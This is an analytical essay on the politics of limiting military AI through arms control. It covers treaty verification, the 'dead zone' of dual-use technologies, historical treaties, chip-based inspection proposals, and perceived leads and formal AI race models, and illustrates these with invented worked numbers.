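Here *p* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *t* is the chance that monitoring catches one that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the reward that the other state can offer for compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating, *G* is what the new weapons would be worth, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose. The cheater loses the reward even if the programme succeeds, because the new weapons then become known.

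Suppose, using invented numbers, that *S* is 4, *G* is 15 and *k* is 1. If *p* is 0.2, cheating is worth 2, and the deal holds if monitoring has at least a 38 per cent chance of catching it. If a more skilled state has a *p* of 0.3, cheating is worth 3.5 and the required chance rises to about 82 per cent. Rivals therefore need to watch a skilled state more closely. A state with a large civilian AI programme is probably more skilled in this sense, at least for capabilities that convert quickly to military use.

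Monitoring can also reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by using what it had learned, in an attack or an arms race, than by keeping the deal. If monitoring reveals that much before it is good enough to deter cheating, no deal is possible.

Iraq in the 1990s is the starkest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question his Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office guarded him, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at these sites and kept doing so after it had suspended its programmes, and Washington took this obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars,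 British admirals feared that inspectors would reveal how far the country's military stocks had dwindled, and ministers feared that France would then stop trusting British promises of protection.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then concluded that it could not accept such visits itself. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access, but inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes the solution, a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads and revealed little else to inspectors.

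Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Those rivalries are therefore worth studying, but the figure does not measure how much of the spending better inspections could have prevented.

### The technologies that are hardest to limit

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) extend this reasoning to explain why states have limited some dual-use technologies and not others. Because almost every technology is dual-use, and dual use alone therefore cannot explain the difference, they rate each technology on two features.

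Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how differently engineers develop the two versions, where and how people use them, and how fast one can become the other. A battleship is easy to distinguish from a cargo ship because it has heavy guns and armour. The harder the two uses are to tell apart, the more closely inspectors have to look.

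Integration is how widely a technology has spread through a country's armed forces and economy. It is high when the technology has many uses and each additional use is cheap. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the inspected state. An inspector who checks a civilian drone factory for armed drones also learns how the company builds its power systems and how many military drones the factory could make in a war. That knowledge would help a competitor or anyone choosing bombing targets.

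The two features give four combinations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970. Two episodes. | Inspections would expose secrets, but states can manage with few or none. Example: warships. Sixteen episodes. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology. Six episodes. | States need intrusive inspections and cannot tolerate them. Example: drones since 2006. Five episodes. |

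Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". To test the theory, they listed every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or as a vehicle for weapons. They found 24. Some changed category over time, so they divided the 24 into 29 episodes and wrote a case study of each. The dead zone contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached an agreement on only one of the five, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, has no system of verification.

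Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are as hard to tell apart as those of most technologies in the dead zone, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, and an inspector at a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West Germany and Japan could therefore accept inspections even though their industries feared commercial spying.

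Long-range missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart between the 1960s and the early 1970s. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the armed forces. The Americans wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The two countries then agreed to limit missiles without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the agreement to better spy satellites. The two explanations are compatible, and Vaynman helped to write both, but satellites improved at about the same time as missiles became easier to recognise, so this case cannot show how much each contributed.

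### Why the anti-satellite talks failed

The main example of arms control where civilian and military technology are hard to tell apart is the attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons. American and Soviet negotiators tried in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Early civilian and military satellites had been easy to tell apart, and in 1967 the two countries agreed to ban nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. But during the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it.

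The Soviet delegation repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, calling it a civilian vehicle, but could not devise a way to prove that it would never attack a satellite. They suspected that Soviet spacecraft might do so too. Inspections might have helped, but by then armed forces used satellites for navigation, targeting and intelligence, and companies used them for communications. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban could not be verified and that disclosing information through inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

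There is good evidence that satellites posed a special problem, beyond the bad relations between the two countries. Vaynman and Volpe note that the first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and that the two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while the satellite talks were making no progress. In 1987 the governments also accepted intrusive inspections of intermediate-range missiles.

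The Reagan administration's argument that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be hard to check is only weak evidence that verification was the decisive problem. The administration also wanted the weapons, and in September 1985 an American fighter destroyed an old satellite with a missile. A government that wants to keep a weapon can truthfully say that a ban would be hard to check, and we can't tell from its public statements which reason mattered more.

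### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to look much like civilian AI from outside, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the software. Inspectors would therefore need access to the systems' inner workings. But armed forces and companies will use AI in so many ways that even limited access could expose other weapons or commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that these difficulties will be insurmountable and will remain even when governments better understand AI's value in war. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also rates civilian and military AI as inseparable, but finds some physical separation between civilian and military nuclear technology. It presents these ratings as qualitative judgements.

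Vaynman and Volpe's 24 technologies do not include AI. They left out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and AI resembles electricity more than a warship. They explain that including such technologies would have made their theory look stronger, since no treaties limit them, but that states would gain little from limiting them anyway. Their conclusion about AI is therefore extrapolated from five episodes in the dead zone, one of which did produce a treaty.

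The theory also fits some limits on AI better than others. A ban on all military AI would require inspectors to separate military from civilian software. A ban on autonomous weapons would instead require them to tell a drone that attacks by itself from one that waits for an operator's approval. Both drones belong to the armed forces, so the inspections would hardly involve civilian AI. The inspected state would worry about its military secrets, but its AI companies would have little to fear.

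Lamberth and Scharre suggest that a limit could apply to features an outsider can see, such as a system's size, weight or payload. For example, inspectors might be able to check a rule against small, cheap drones that carry explosives and lack a radio link, if they could examine the drones. But adding a radio is easy, and a drone with a radio can still attack without using it.

### When better inspections make the leader less willing

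Suppose the worked example now includes inspections. Inspectors reduce the chance of undetected cheating (*q*) from 0.5 to 0.1, but their visits to AI companies raise the civilian cost (*c*) from 1 to 2. As before, the leading state signs if its total is below 4.5.

| Leading state | *a* | *c* | *qd* | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without inspections | 3 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 5 | Refuses |
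| With intrusive inspections | 3 | 2 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 5.2 | Refuses |
| With inspections that protect secrets | 3 | 1.2 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 4.4 | Signs |

Intrusive inspections catch most cheating but still make the state less willing to sign, because they reduce its expected damage by 0.8 while exposing commercial secrets, a loss of 1. With equally effective inspections, the state signs as long as that loss stays below 1.3. The example counts only commercial secrets, so the state would have another reason to refuse if inspectors also learned military secrets.

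Governments could make checking easier by limiting the civilian technology too. Coe and Vaynman note that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles. Nobody would then have had to tell a military lorry from a civilian one, so the ban would have been simple to check, but it would have ruined the economy. In the example, such a ban would bring *q* close to zero and make *c* enormous.

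### Inspecting the biotechnology and chemical industries

Nobody could reliably check whether states were complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union joined it and then built a vast secret weapons programme, partly inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines. In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would require states to declare certain laboratories and factories and admit international visitors.

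The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. His two objections match the two problems of the dead zone. The American drug industry, the largest in the world, had opposed routine visits to its plants because a visitor might learn how a company grew a valuable micro-organism.

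The case only partly supports the idea that a large civilian industry makes a state resist inspections. The European Union was ready to continue with the text, even though members such as Britain and Germany had large drug companies. American officials also had military secrets to protect. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that the United States had been running secret biodefence projects, including one to build and test a model of a Soviet germ bomb.

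The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, provides for inspections even though it covers a much larger civilian industry. The American trade association for chemical companies advised the negotiators for years, and companies took part in trial inspections. The treaty sorts chemicals into lists by how useful they are for weapons, and plants that make the less dangerous ones face lighter checks. Inspectors may stay no more than 24 hours at a plant that makes chemicals on the third list. When one member accuses another and demands a special inspection, the accused can cover equipment and put away documents unrelated to the complaint.

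The companies then lobbied the US Senate to approve the treaty, which it did in April 1997. They wanted to distance themselves from poison gas and avoid losing trade, because the treaty restricts sales of some chemicals to countries outside it. However, a 1998 US law forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country and allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

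Vaynman and Volpe attribute the difference between the treaties to how widely armed forces use each technology. Chemicals are used throughout the economy, but chemical weapons have only a small, specialised role in armed forces. An inspector in a pesticide factory might learn trade secrets but would learn little about the country's other military capabilities. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, AI would be harder to inspect than chemicals mainly because armed forces use it so widely, and less because its civilian industry is large.

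Another difference is that most large armed forces had come to think chemical weapons had limited value, so they gave up little. After the trial inspections, American chemical companies also knew roughly what real ones would involve. AI companies have had no such trials for a limit on military AI, and a few practice inspections would give a better idea of *c* than more theory would.

### Limiting what armed forces do

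Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states facing the dead zone should limit behaviour rather than capabilities. Other states can often see what an armed force does without knowing how its equipment works, but they can respond only after the damage is done.

A ban on destructive anti-satellite tests can be checked without inspecting spacecraft, because such a test scatters debris that radars around the world can track. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the earth. That December, 155 states supported the idea in the UN General Assembly, while Russia and China voted against it. The United States had the largest commercial space industry, and it led this effort perhaps because it also had the most satellites to lose to debris. A large civilian sector can thus give a state a reason to want a limit.

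The ban on blinding lasers also avoids technical details. As Lamberth and Scharre explain, it covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on a laser's power. Permanent eye injuries among soldiers would be evidence of a violation.

The wreckage from an attack looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. Outsiders could check some proposed rules, such as limits on types of target, by looking at what was hit, but they would need the attacker's records to check human control. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed that armed forces keep sealed records of each attack, including the operator's orders. The state would give a treaty body a digital fingerprint of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If another state later complained, the attacker could open the record and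 prove that it was the original. The method would expose a state that altered its records afterwards, but not one that recorded false orders from the start or left an attack out. Few armies would welcome the requirement in wartime.

### What could be checked through chips and data centres

Researchers have recently proposed ways to verify agreements on AI by monitoring the chips that train and run it. Most focus on the most powerful models and the catastrophes they might cause, so they solve only part of the problem of verifying limits on military AI.

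Inspectors first have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can find most data centres with computing power equal to at least 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a twelve-metre container. The 10,000-chip threshold rests on a single study, and a state that tried to hide a larger site might succeed. Even when satellites find a data centre, their images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a shopping assistant or a program that identifies tanks.

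Inspectors need evidence from inside to tell civilian and military AI apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that could each provide it. Chips could keep secure logs of their work, devices could copy the data that passes between chips, and sensors could compare power use with the owner's declared work. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Inspectors would run tests on the models, data and code without taking them away. If this worked, it would do for AI roughly what the neutron detector did for missiles, and would put little burden on civilian work.

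Baker and colleagues list limits on powerful models specialised for military purposes as one possible use of their verification methods. An agreement might restrict training on weapons data. But they add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications, and their methods deal with thousands of chips running for months. They would miss a small model that recognises vehicles from the air. They would also miss an ordinary commercial model that an army adopts after training, since its training would contain nothing suspicious. Inspectors would have to monitor how people use the model, which is more intrusive and exposes military work directly.

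Estimates of when such methods could be ready differ. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, finds that states could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also concludes that verification of many agreements is feasible, but warns that most of the methods it covers need years of research. One of the main difficulties it lists is classifying what chips are doing when their owner wants to deceive inspectors, which a limit on military use would require.

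A stricter approach is to restrict AI training regardless of its purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would prohibit anyone from doing large-scale training. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and any chips that inspectors could not verify would have to be switched off. This is easier to check because inspectors would not have to tell civilian training from military training. But it would restrict civilian companies too, and a state with many such companies would lose the most. It would also do little about the small models that steer drones.

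Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, come closest to a method for checking a weapon itself. They propose attaching a secure processor to an AI chip to prove facts about what the chip is doing, or to block forbidden uses. A state might use one to prove that its drones require human approval before they attack. Aarne and Petrie call the idea speculative. They do not know how to stop an army from replacing the chip when war begins, or how to let rivals check the installation without learning too much about the drone. They also consider civilian chips that would shut down if someone used them in a weapon, but note that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone carries parcels or bombs.

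Verification through chips is therefore most promising for large data centres and least promising for autonomous weapons, the one kind of military AI for which states are discussing a treaty. Better AI could also help inspectors sort through satellite images. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) cautions that technology that improves monitoring can improve espionage too, so it does not always make an agreement easier.

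### Whether inspections cost a leader more

Vaynman and Volpe explain why states as a group fail to limit certain technologies. The difficulty of checking compliance doesn't explain why some states sign limits and others refuse, unless it is a bigger problem for some states than for others.

The worked example produces such a difference if the cost of inspections rises with the size of the civilian sector. If intrusive inspections double the trailing state's civilian cost from 0.2 to 0.4 and the leader's from 1 to 2, the trailing state's total falls from −1.8 to −2.4. Inspections then make the trailing state more willing to sign and the leader less willing. If inspections instead added 0.5 to each state's cost, both totals would fall by 0.3 and both states would be more willing to sign. The theory therefore supports the argument only if inspections harm large civilian sectors more than small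 ones.

States that invest heavily in civilian AI probably do suffer more from commercial spying. A state whose companies have the best models has more to lose from foreign inspections and more sites to open. The American rejection of the proposed verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention fits this pattern. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an exception, because the countries with the largest chemical industries accepted inspections once their companies had helped to design them.

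Coe and Vaynman argue that a skilled state can cheat faster, so its rivals will demand closer monitoring of it. But they also argue that inspections are safer for a country where private firms own the sites and a free press already reports on much of what happens. By that reasoning, inspections of AI companies should worry the United States less than China. Russia has a smaller civilian AI sector than either, but its government is secretive and inspections of its weapons could expose a great deal, so it could have strong reasons to refuse them that are unrelated to civilian AI.

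The proposals in Geneva do not include inspections of AI companies, so the burden of inspections cannot directly explain why states reject the proposals. A government might fear that a protocol without inspections would lead to one with them, as members of the Biological Weapons Convention attempted two decades after it took effect. Apart from that concern, a treaty without inspections places little burden on a state's AI industry but makes it hard to check whether rivals comply. A state could refuse the treaty because it cannot check its rivals, whether its own AI industry is large or small.

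## Perceived military advantage and the arms race

A government decides whether to accept limits on military AI based on what it believes about its military prospects, even if those beliefs are wrong. It may believe that it is ahead in military AI, that moving first would bring a lasting lead, or that falling behind would be disastrous. Vladimir Putin implied the last two in 2017, when he said that the country that led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Paul Scharre wrote in "Killer Apps" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2019) that this view had become common in other capitals. A state can hold one of these beliefs without the others. It may be ahead but think its lead is worth little, or know it is behind and still expect the leader's advantage to last for decades.

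### Who is ahead

Most comparisons put the United States ahead of China in AI models, but analysts disagree about how far. NIPP (2026), a hawkish American think tank, considers China behind in both foundation models and the hardware that runs them. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026), a technology investor with money in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups, thinks China's AI industry is approaching parity. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, finds that open models have repeatedly caught up with the best closed ones within months. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a gap of some months is a reasonable estimate, though all these assessments are judgements rather than measurements.

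Which side seems ahead also depends on what one counts, so Chinese generals can conclude that they lead by counting drones, and American generals can conclude the same by counting chips. Ferguson thinks military power will come from drone factories, AI models and data centres, training data, and the ability to organise them. He expects Chinese manufacturers to build 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, a figure that appears to include civilian ones, while a Pentagon plan of December 2025 aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027. But China has not fought a war since 1979, so it has much less battlefield data than the United States or Ukraine.

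Secrecy makes it harder for states to compare their military AI with that of their rivals. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) points out that a rival's progress in AI is harder to observe than its construction of an aircraft carrier, so a state may assume the worst. In the roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and International Security*, introduced by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, the engineer Missy Cummings argues that a country could benefit from pretending to have advanced military AI, because its rivals might waste money trying to match it.

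In the worked example, a state refuses a treaty if its expected lead, the cost to its civilian sector and the expected damage from cheating add up to more than 4.5, the harm an arms race would do. Suppose two states each expect to lead by 3, with a civilian cost of 1 and expected damage from cheating of 1. Each state's total is 5, so both refuse, although at most one can be right about its lead. If both knew they were evenly matched, each state's total would be 2 and both would sign.

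### How long a lead lasts

Horowitz argues that a lead in military AI will be short-lived if the technology comes mainly from the civilian sector. Companies sell civilian technology abroad, and competitors have a commercial reason to copy it. In the nineteenth century, railways let armies move troops much faster, but businesses also wanted them for shipping goods. Dense networks soon spread around the world, and no country could easily keep a military advantage in railways. Stealth aircraft spread far more slowly because they are expensive, complex and useless to civilians.

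If AI resembles railways, many countries will compete, as they did over steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century. But Horowitz also considers two situations in which the first state to succeed would keep its lead for longer. The most valuable military uses, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, may have no civilian counterpart, or the computing power needed to train such systems may cost more than most countries can afford.

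The argument from civilian AI assumes both that civilian work converts easily to military use and that a large civilian base brings a large military lead. These assumptions are in tension, because if the leader's armed forces can easily adopt a product, a rival that buys or copies it probably can too. Leads are therefore likely to be shortest in the uses that convert fastest, such as translation and programming. Ding and Dafoe's work on electricity partly answers this objection, since a rival can copy a model in hours but needs years to train a large workforce of engineers.

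The first state to develop a technology is also not always the first to use it well. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its admirals wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies made the carrier a striking force in its own right. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany won the Battle of France by combining them better.

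Charles Ferguson expects leads to last longer. He compares early drone warfare to the early internet industry, in which a few giant firms replaced many small ones. He predicts that large powers will control enormous drone forces through military AI running in data centres, though he concedes that many second-tier powers could soon have significant forces of their own. The disagreement matters because a lead is worth less if it ends sooner. If the leading state in the worked example expected its advantage to last half as long, the advantage would be worth 1.5 instead of 3, the state's total would fall to 3.5, and it would sign.

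### What falling behind would cost

The industrial revolution is the best historical evidence that falling behind can be disastrous. In 1790 China made roughly a third of the world's manufactured goods, and Europe and India about a quarter each. By 1900, according to Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Europe's share was 62 per cent, China's 6 per cent and India's less than 2 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. But this took over a century and happened because Europe industrialised its whole economy. A state that signed a ban on autonomous weapons could still use AI throughout its economy, so it would not risk falling behind in this way.

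Some writers expect governments to take extreme risks to avoid falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of a superintelligent AI if they found trailing a rival unacceptable. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the same reasoning, in which states race despite a high chance of catastrophe because they think defeat would be worse.

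However, fear of falling behind can also be a reason to sign, if a state thinks it is more likely to fall behind in a race than under a treaty. Suppose a state that falls decisively behind loses 4 in addition to the losses already in the worked example, and that under the treaty its rival has an even chance of pulling ahead by cheating. Signing then adds an expected loss of 2. If a leader sees a one-in-four chance of losing a race, racing adds an expected loss of only 1, so the fear makes it less willing to sign. The fear makes a trailing state more willing to sign if it sees a three-in-four chance of losing, because racing then adds an expected loss of 3.

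In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they fall behind. Participants competed in pairs over at least five rounds. After the fifth, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Every unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

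Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In analyses they had not planned in advance, they found that the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking than that falling behind makes them reckless. The players were also individuals in a game, without the accountability to a parliament or general staff that state decision-makers may have.

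### When states give up useful weapons

Perceived military value also affects which weapons states agree to limit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed attempts at arms control from ancient bans on poison to the recent treaty on cluster munitions. They weighed a weapon's perceived military value against its perceived horribleness and asked whether a limit was feasible. They found that military value mattered most, and that a limit was more feasible if only a few states needed to agree.

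Complete bans have generally lasted better than partial ones. In the early twentieth century, states tried to restrict what submarines and bombers could attack, but in wartime they came to attack forbidden targets as well. The ban on poison gas was simpler. Gas has some military value, since even the threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which restrict their breathing and spoil their aim. Most states have still refrained from using it because they think the suffering outweighs the advantage and fear that an enemy would respond with gas.

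Scharre and Lamberth find that fear of retaliation restrains states much more than legal duty does. States used gas in the First World War despite a binding agreement against it, while the United States and the Soviet Union both held back from neutron bombs without any agreement. If they are right, whether the major powers would expect their rivals to respond to a violation in kind matters more than whether the Geneva instrument is binding.

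New weapons are harder to limit because nobody yet knows how useful or how horrible they will be. At The Hague in 1899, delegates banned shells that spread gas but not gas released from canisters, which Germany used in the First World War. Governments must guess at the value of autonomous weapons, whereas armies had used landmines for decades before the ban. Scharre and Lamberth's account also risks circularity, because one can easily infer that a weapon was valuable from states' refusal to give it up.

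### Treaties that freeze a lead

A state may want a treaty because it is ahead. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that states have used arms control to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or to make war less likely. A state can seek stricter limits on its rival than on itself, or an equal limit on a weapon that would help its rival more.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did both. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the negotiations by offering to scrap 30 battleships and other large warships, half of them still under construction, if Britain scrapped 23 and Japan 25. Arms Control Wonk (2012), an arms control blog, gives the totals as 846,000 American tons, 583,000 British tons and 449,000 Japanese tons. The treaty fixed American and Japanese battleship strength at a ratio of ten to six. In return the United States agreed not to fortify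 its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage close to home.

Scharre and Lamberth write that a primary motive of the signatories was to avoid an expensive arms race. The United States had the world's largest industrial economy and could have outbuilt Japan, yet it proposed the deepest cuts. If a large civilian base made states refuse limits, one would expect the United States to have opposed them.

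Maurer's main case is the 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Senior Pentagon officials expected American strengths in electronics and computing to produce far better defences than the Soviet Union could build. But in August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase of an American system only by the vice-president's casting vote. These officials then began to favour a strict limit, since it would hold the Soviet Union to the small number of sites that Congress was willing to fund.

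When Congress seemed likely to fund more sites, the same officials wanted the treaty to allow four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviet Union insisted on equal numbers, and the treaty allowed two each. The officials accepted the limit partly to hold back the Soviet Union until the United States could use its technological advantage. The treaty also allowed research into more advanced defences and let either country withdraw if its supreme interests were at stake. The United States withdrew in 2002.

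In the worked example, the leader would sign if the treaty preserved more than 0.5 of its expected lead of 3. The trailing state would sign even if the treaty preserved the whole lead, because its total would still rise from −1.8 to 1.2. Such a deal should be easy to reach, so the lack of one needs an explanation.

Military AI is hard to limit partly because it has no unit of measurement comparable to the tonnage navies used for battleships. Chips are the nearest equivalent, but a small number of them can train a useful model for a drone. A ban on autonomous weapons would hold every state at zero instead of fixing a ratio between their forces, but the leader would keep its advantage in intelligence and planning. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers that describe traditional arms control as ill-suited to very advanced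 AI and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel". A cartel could preserve its members' lead, but other states would have little reason to respect it.

American hawks also doubt that a limit would restrain both sides. NIPP argues that China would benefit from slowing other countries down while speeding up its own work, and that the Communist Party would make sure China broke the rules. A leading state that believes this will expect to lose its lead under a limit that applies equally to everyone.

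If Horowitz is right that leads are short, a leading state has more reason to freeze the military balance while it is ahead. A leading state that refuses probably expects its advantage to last or grow, or doubts that its rivals would comply. This weakens the argument that civilian AI investment makes states resist limits, because a large civilian AI base gives a state a reason to refuse only when it also holds one of these beliefs.

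### From civilian investment to an arms race

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race as abnormally fast, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more roughly comparable states, caused by their military rivalry and not by domestic factors. The security dilemma is a broader concept. Political scientist Robert Jervis described it in 1978 as a situation in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe.

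The political scientist Charles Glaser pointed out that making a rival less secure is not necessarily bad for the state that arms, because it may deter an attack. But if the rival arms in response, both states may spend more to keep the same balance, or change warfare in a way that leaves both in greater danger.

Civilian AI could set off an arms race because outsiders find it hard to tell from military AI. China's national AI strategy of 2017 covered both its economy and its armed forces. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that two years later the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he called on technology companies to work with the military. Refusing a treaty could add to the suspicion. A government may refuse only because it doubts that anyone could check compliance, but its rivals may conclude that it plans to build the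 weapons. The evidence that refusal has this effect is thin, since governments have many other reasons to suspect one another.

There is better evidence that states build weapons because they think a rival is building them. German interest in chemical weapons in the First World War arose partly from fear of French work on poison gas. States may next compete to make military decisions faster. Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if the decisions were worse. An armed force that keeps a person in charge of each attack may fear losing to one that does not.

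The table starts with two states that know they are equally matched and shows how suspicion and building weapons could increase what each state loses by signing. Both states have the same values, and each signs if its total is below 4.5.

| Situation | *a* | *c* | *qd* | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows they are level | 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 2 | Both sign |
| Each suspects that the other's civilian programme hides military work | 0 | 1 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 2.6 | Both sign |
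| Each also builds weapons, so cheating could do more damage | 0 | 1 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 4.2 | Both sign |
| Each also thinks its own weapons have put it ahead by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 5.2 | Both refuse |

With these numbers, fear alone does not stop the states from signing. They refuse only when each also becomes overconfident.

Domestic politics can speed up the arms race. Transformer reports that two military suppliers, Palantir and Scale AI, pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Spending that results from such lobbying is only partly a response to a rival, so it fits Wallace's definition poorly. Even if a treaty reassured each government about the other, the companies would still have a reason to ask for more spending.

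### Formal models of AI races

In the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, knowing more about one's rivals can, surprisingly, make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents this model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

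A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, which is an extreme form of the belief that falling behind would be disastrous.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that is more than 1. More enmity or more teams therefore mean less safety. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team only has to stay ahead of the second. It chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, where Δ is the gap between them, or full safety if the gap is at least as large as *e*. When its lead is narrow, it has to take large risks, because otherwise the second team could overtake it by taking even more risk.

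For two teams with *e* = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Capability matters less (μ = 1) | Capability matters more (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

However, when enmity is low and capability matters little, teams that know everyone's capabilities can be safer than teams that know only their own.

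In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how much risk to take while racing, but they have no option to sign a treaty. The model therefore need not contradict the worked example, where two states that know they are level both sign. If a race between equals is more dangerous, a treaty becomes more attractive. But equality could also make cheating more tempting, because a small secret gain might decide the race.

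Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, find that information about rivals' capabilities can raise or lower the pressure on states to take risks when developing a dangerous military technology. The pressure falls if states learn that their capabilities are far apart and rises if they learn that they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

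*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), models two states that choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of experts. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the cost of a catastrophe and how uncertain the states are that superintelligence can be built.

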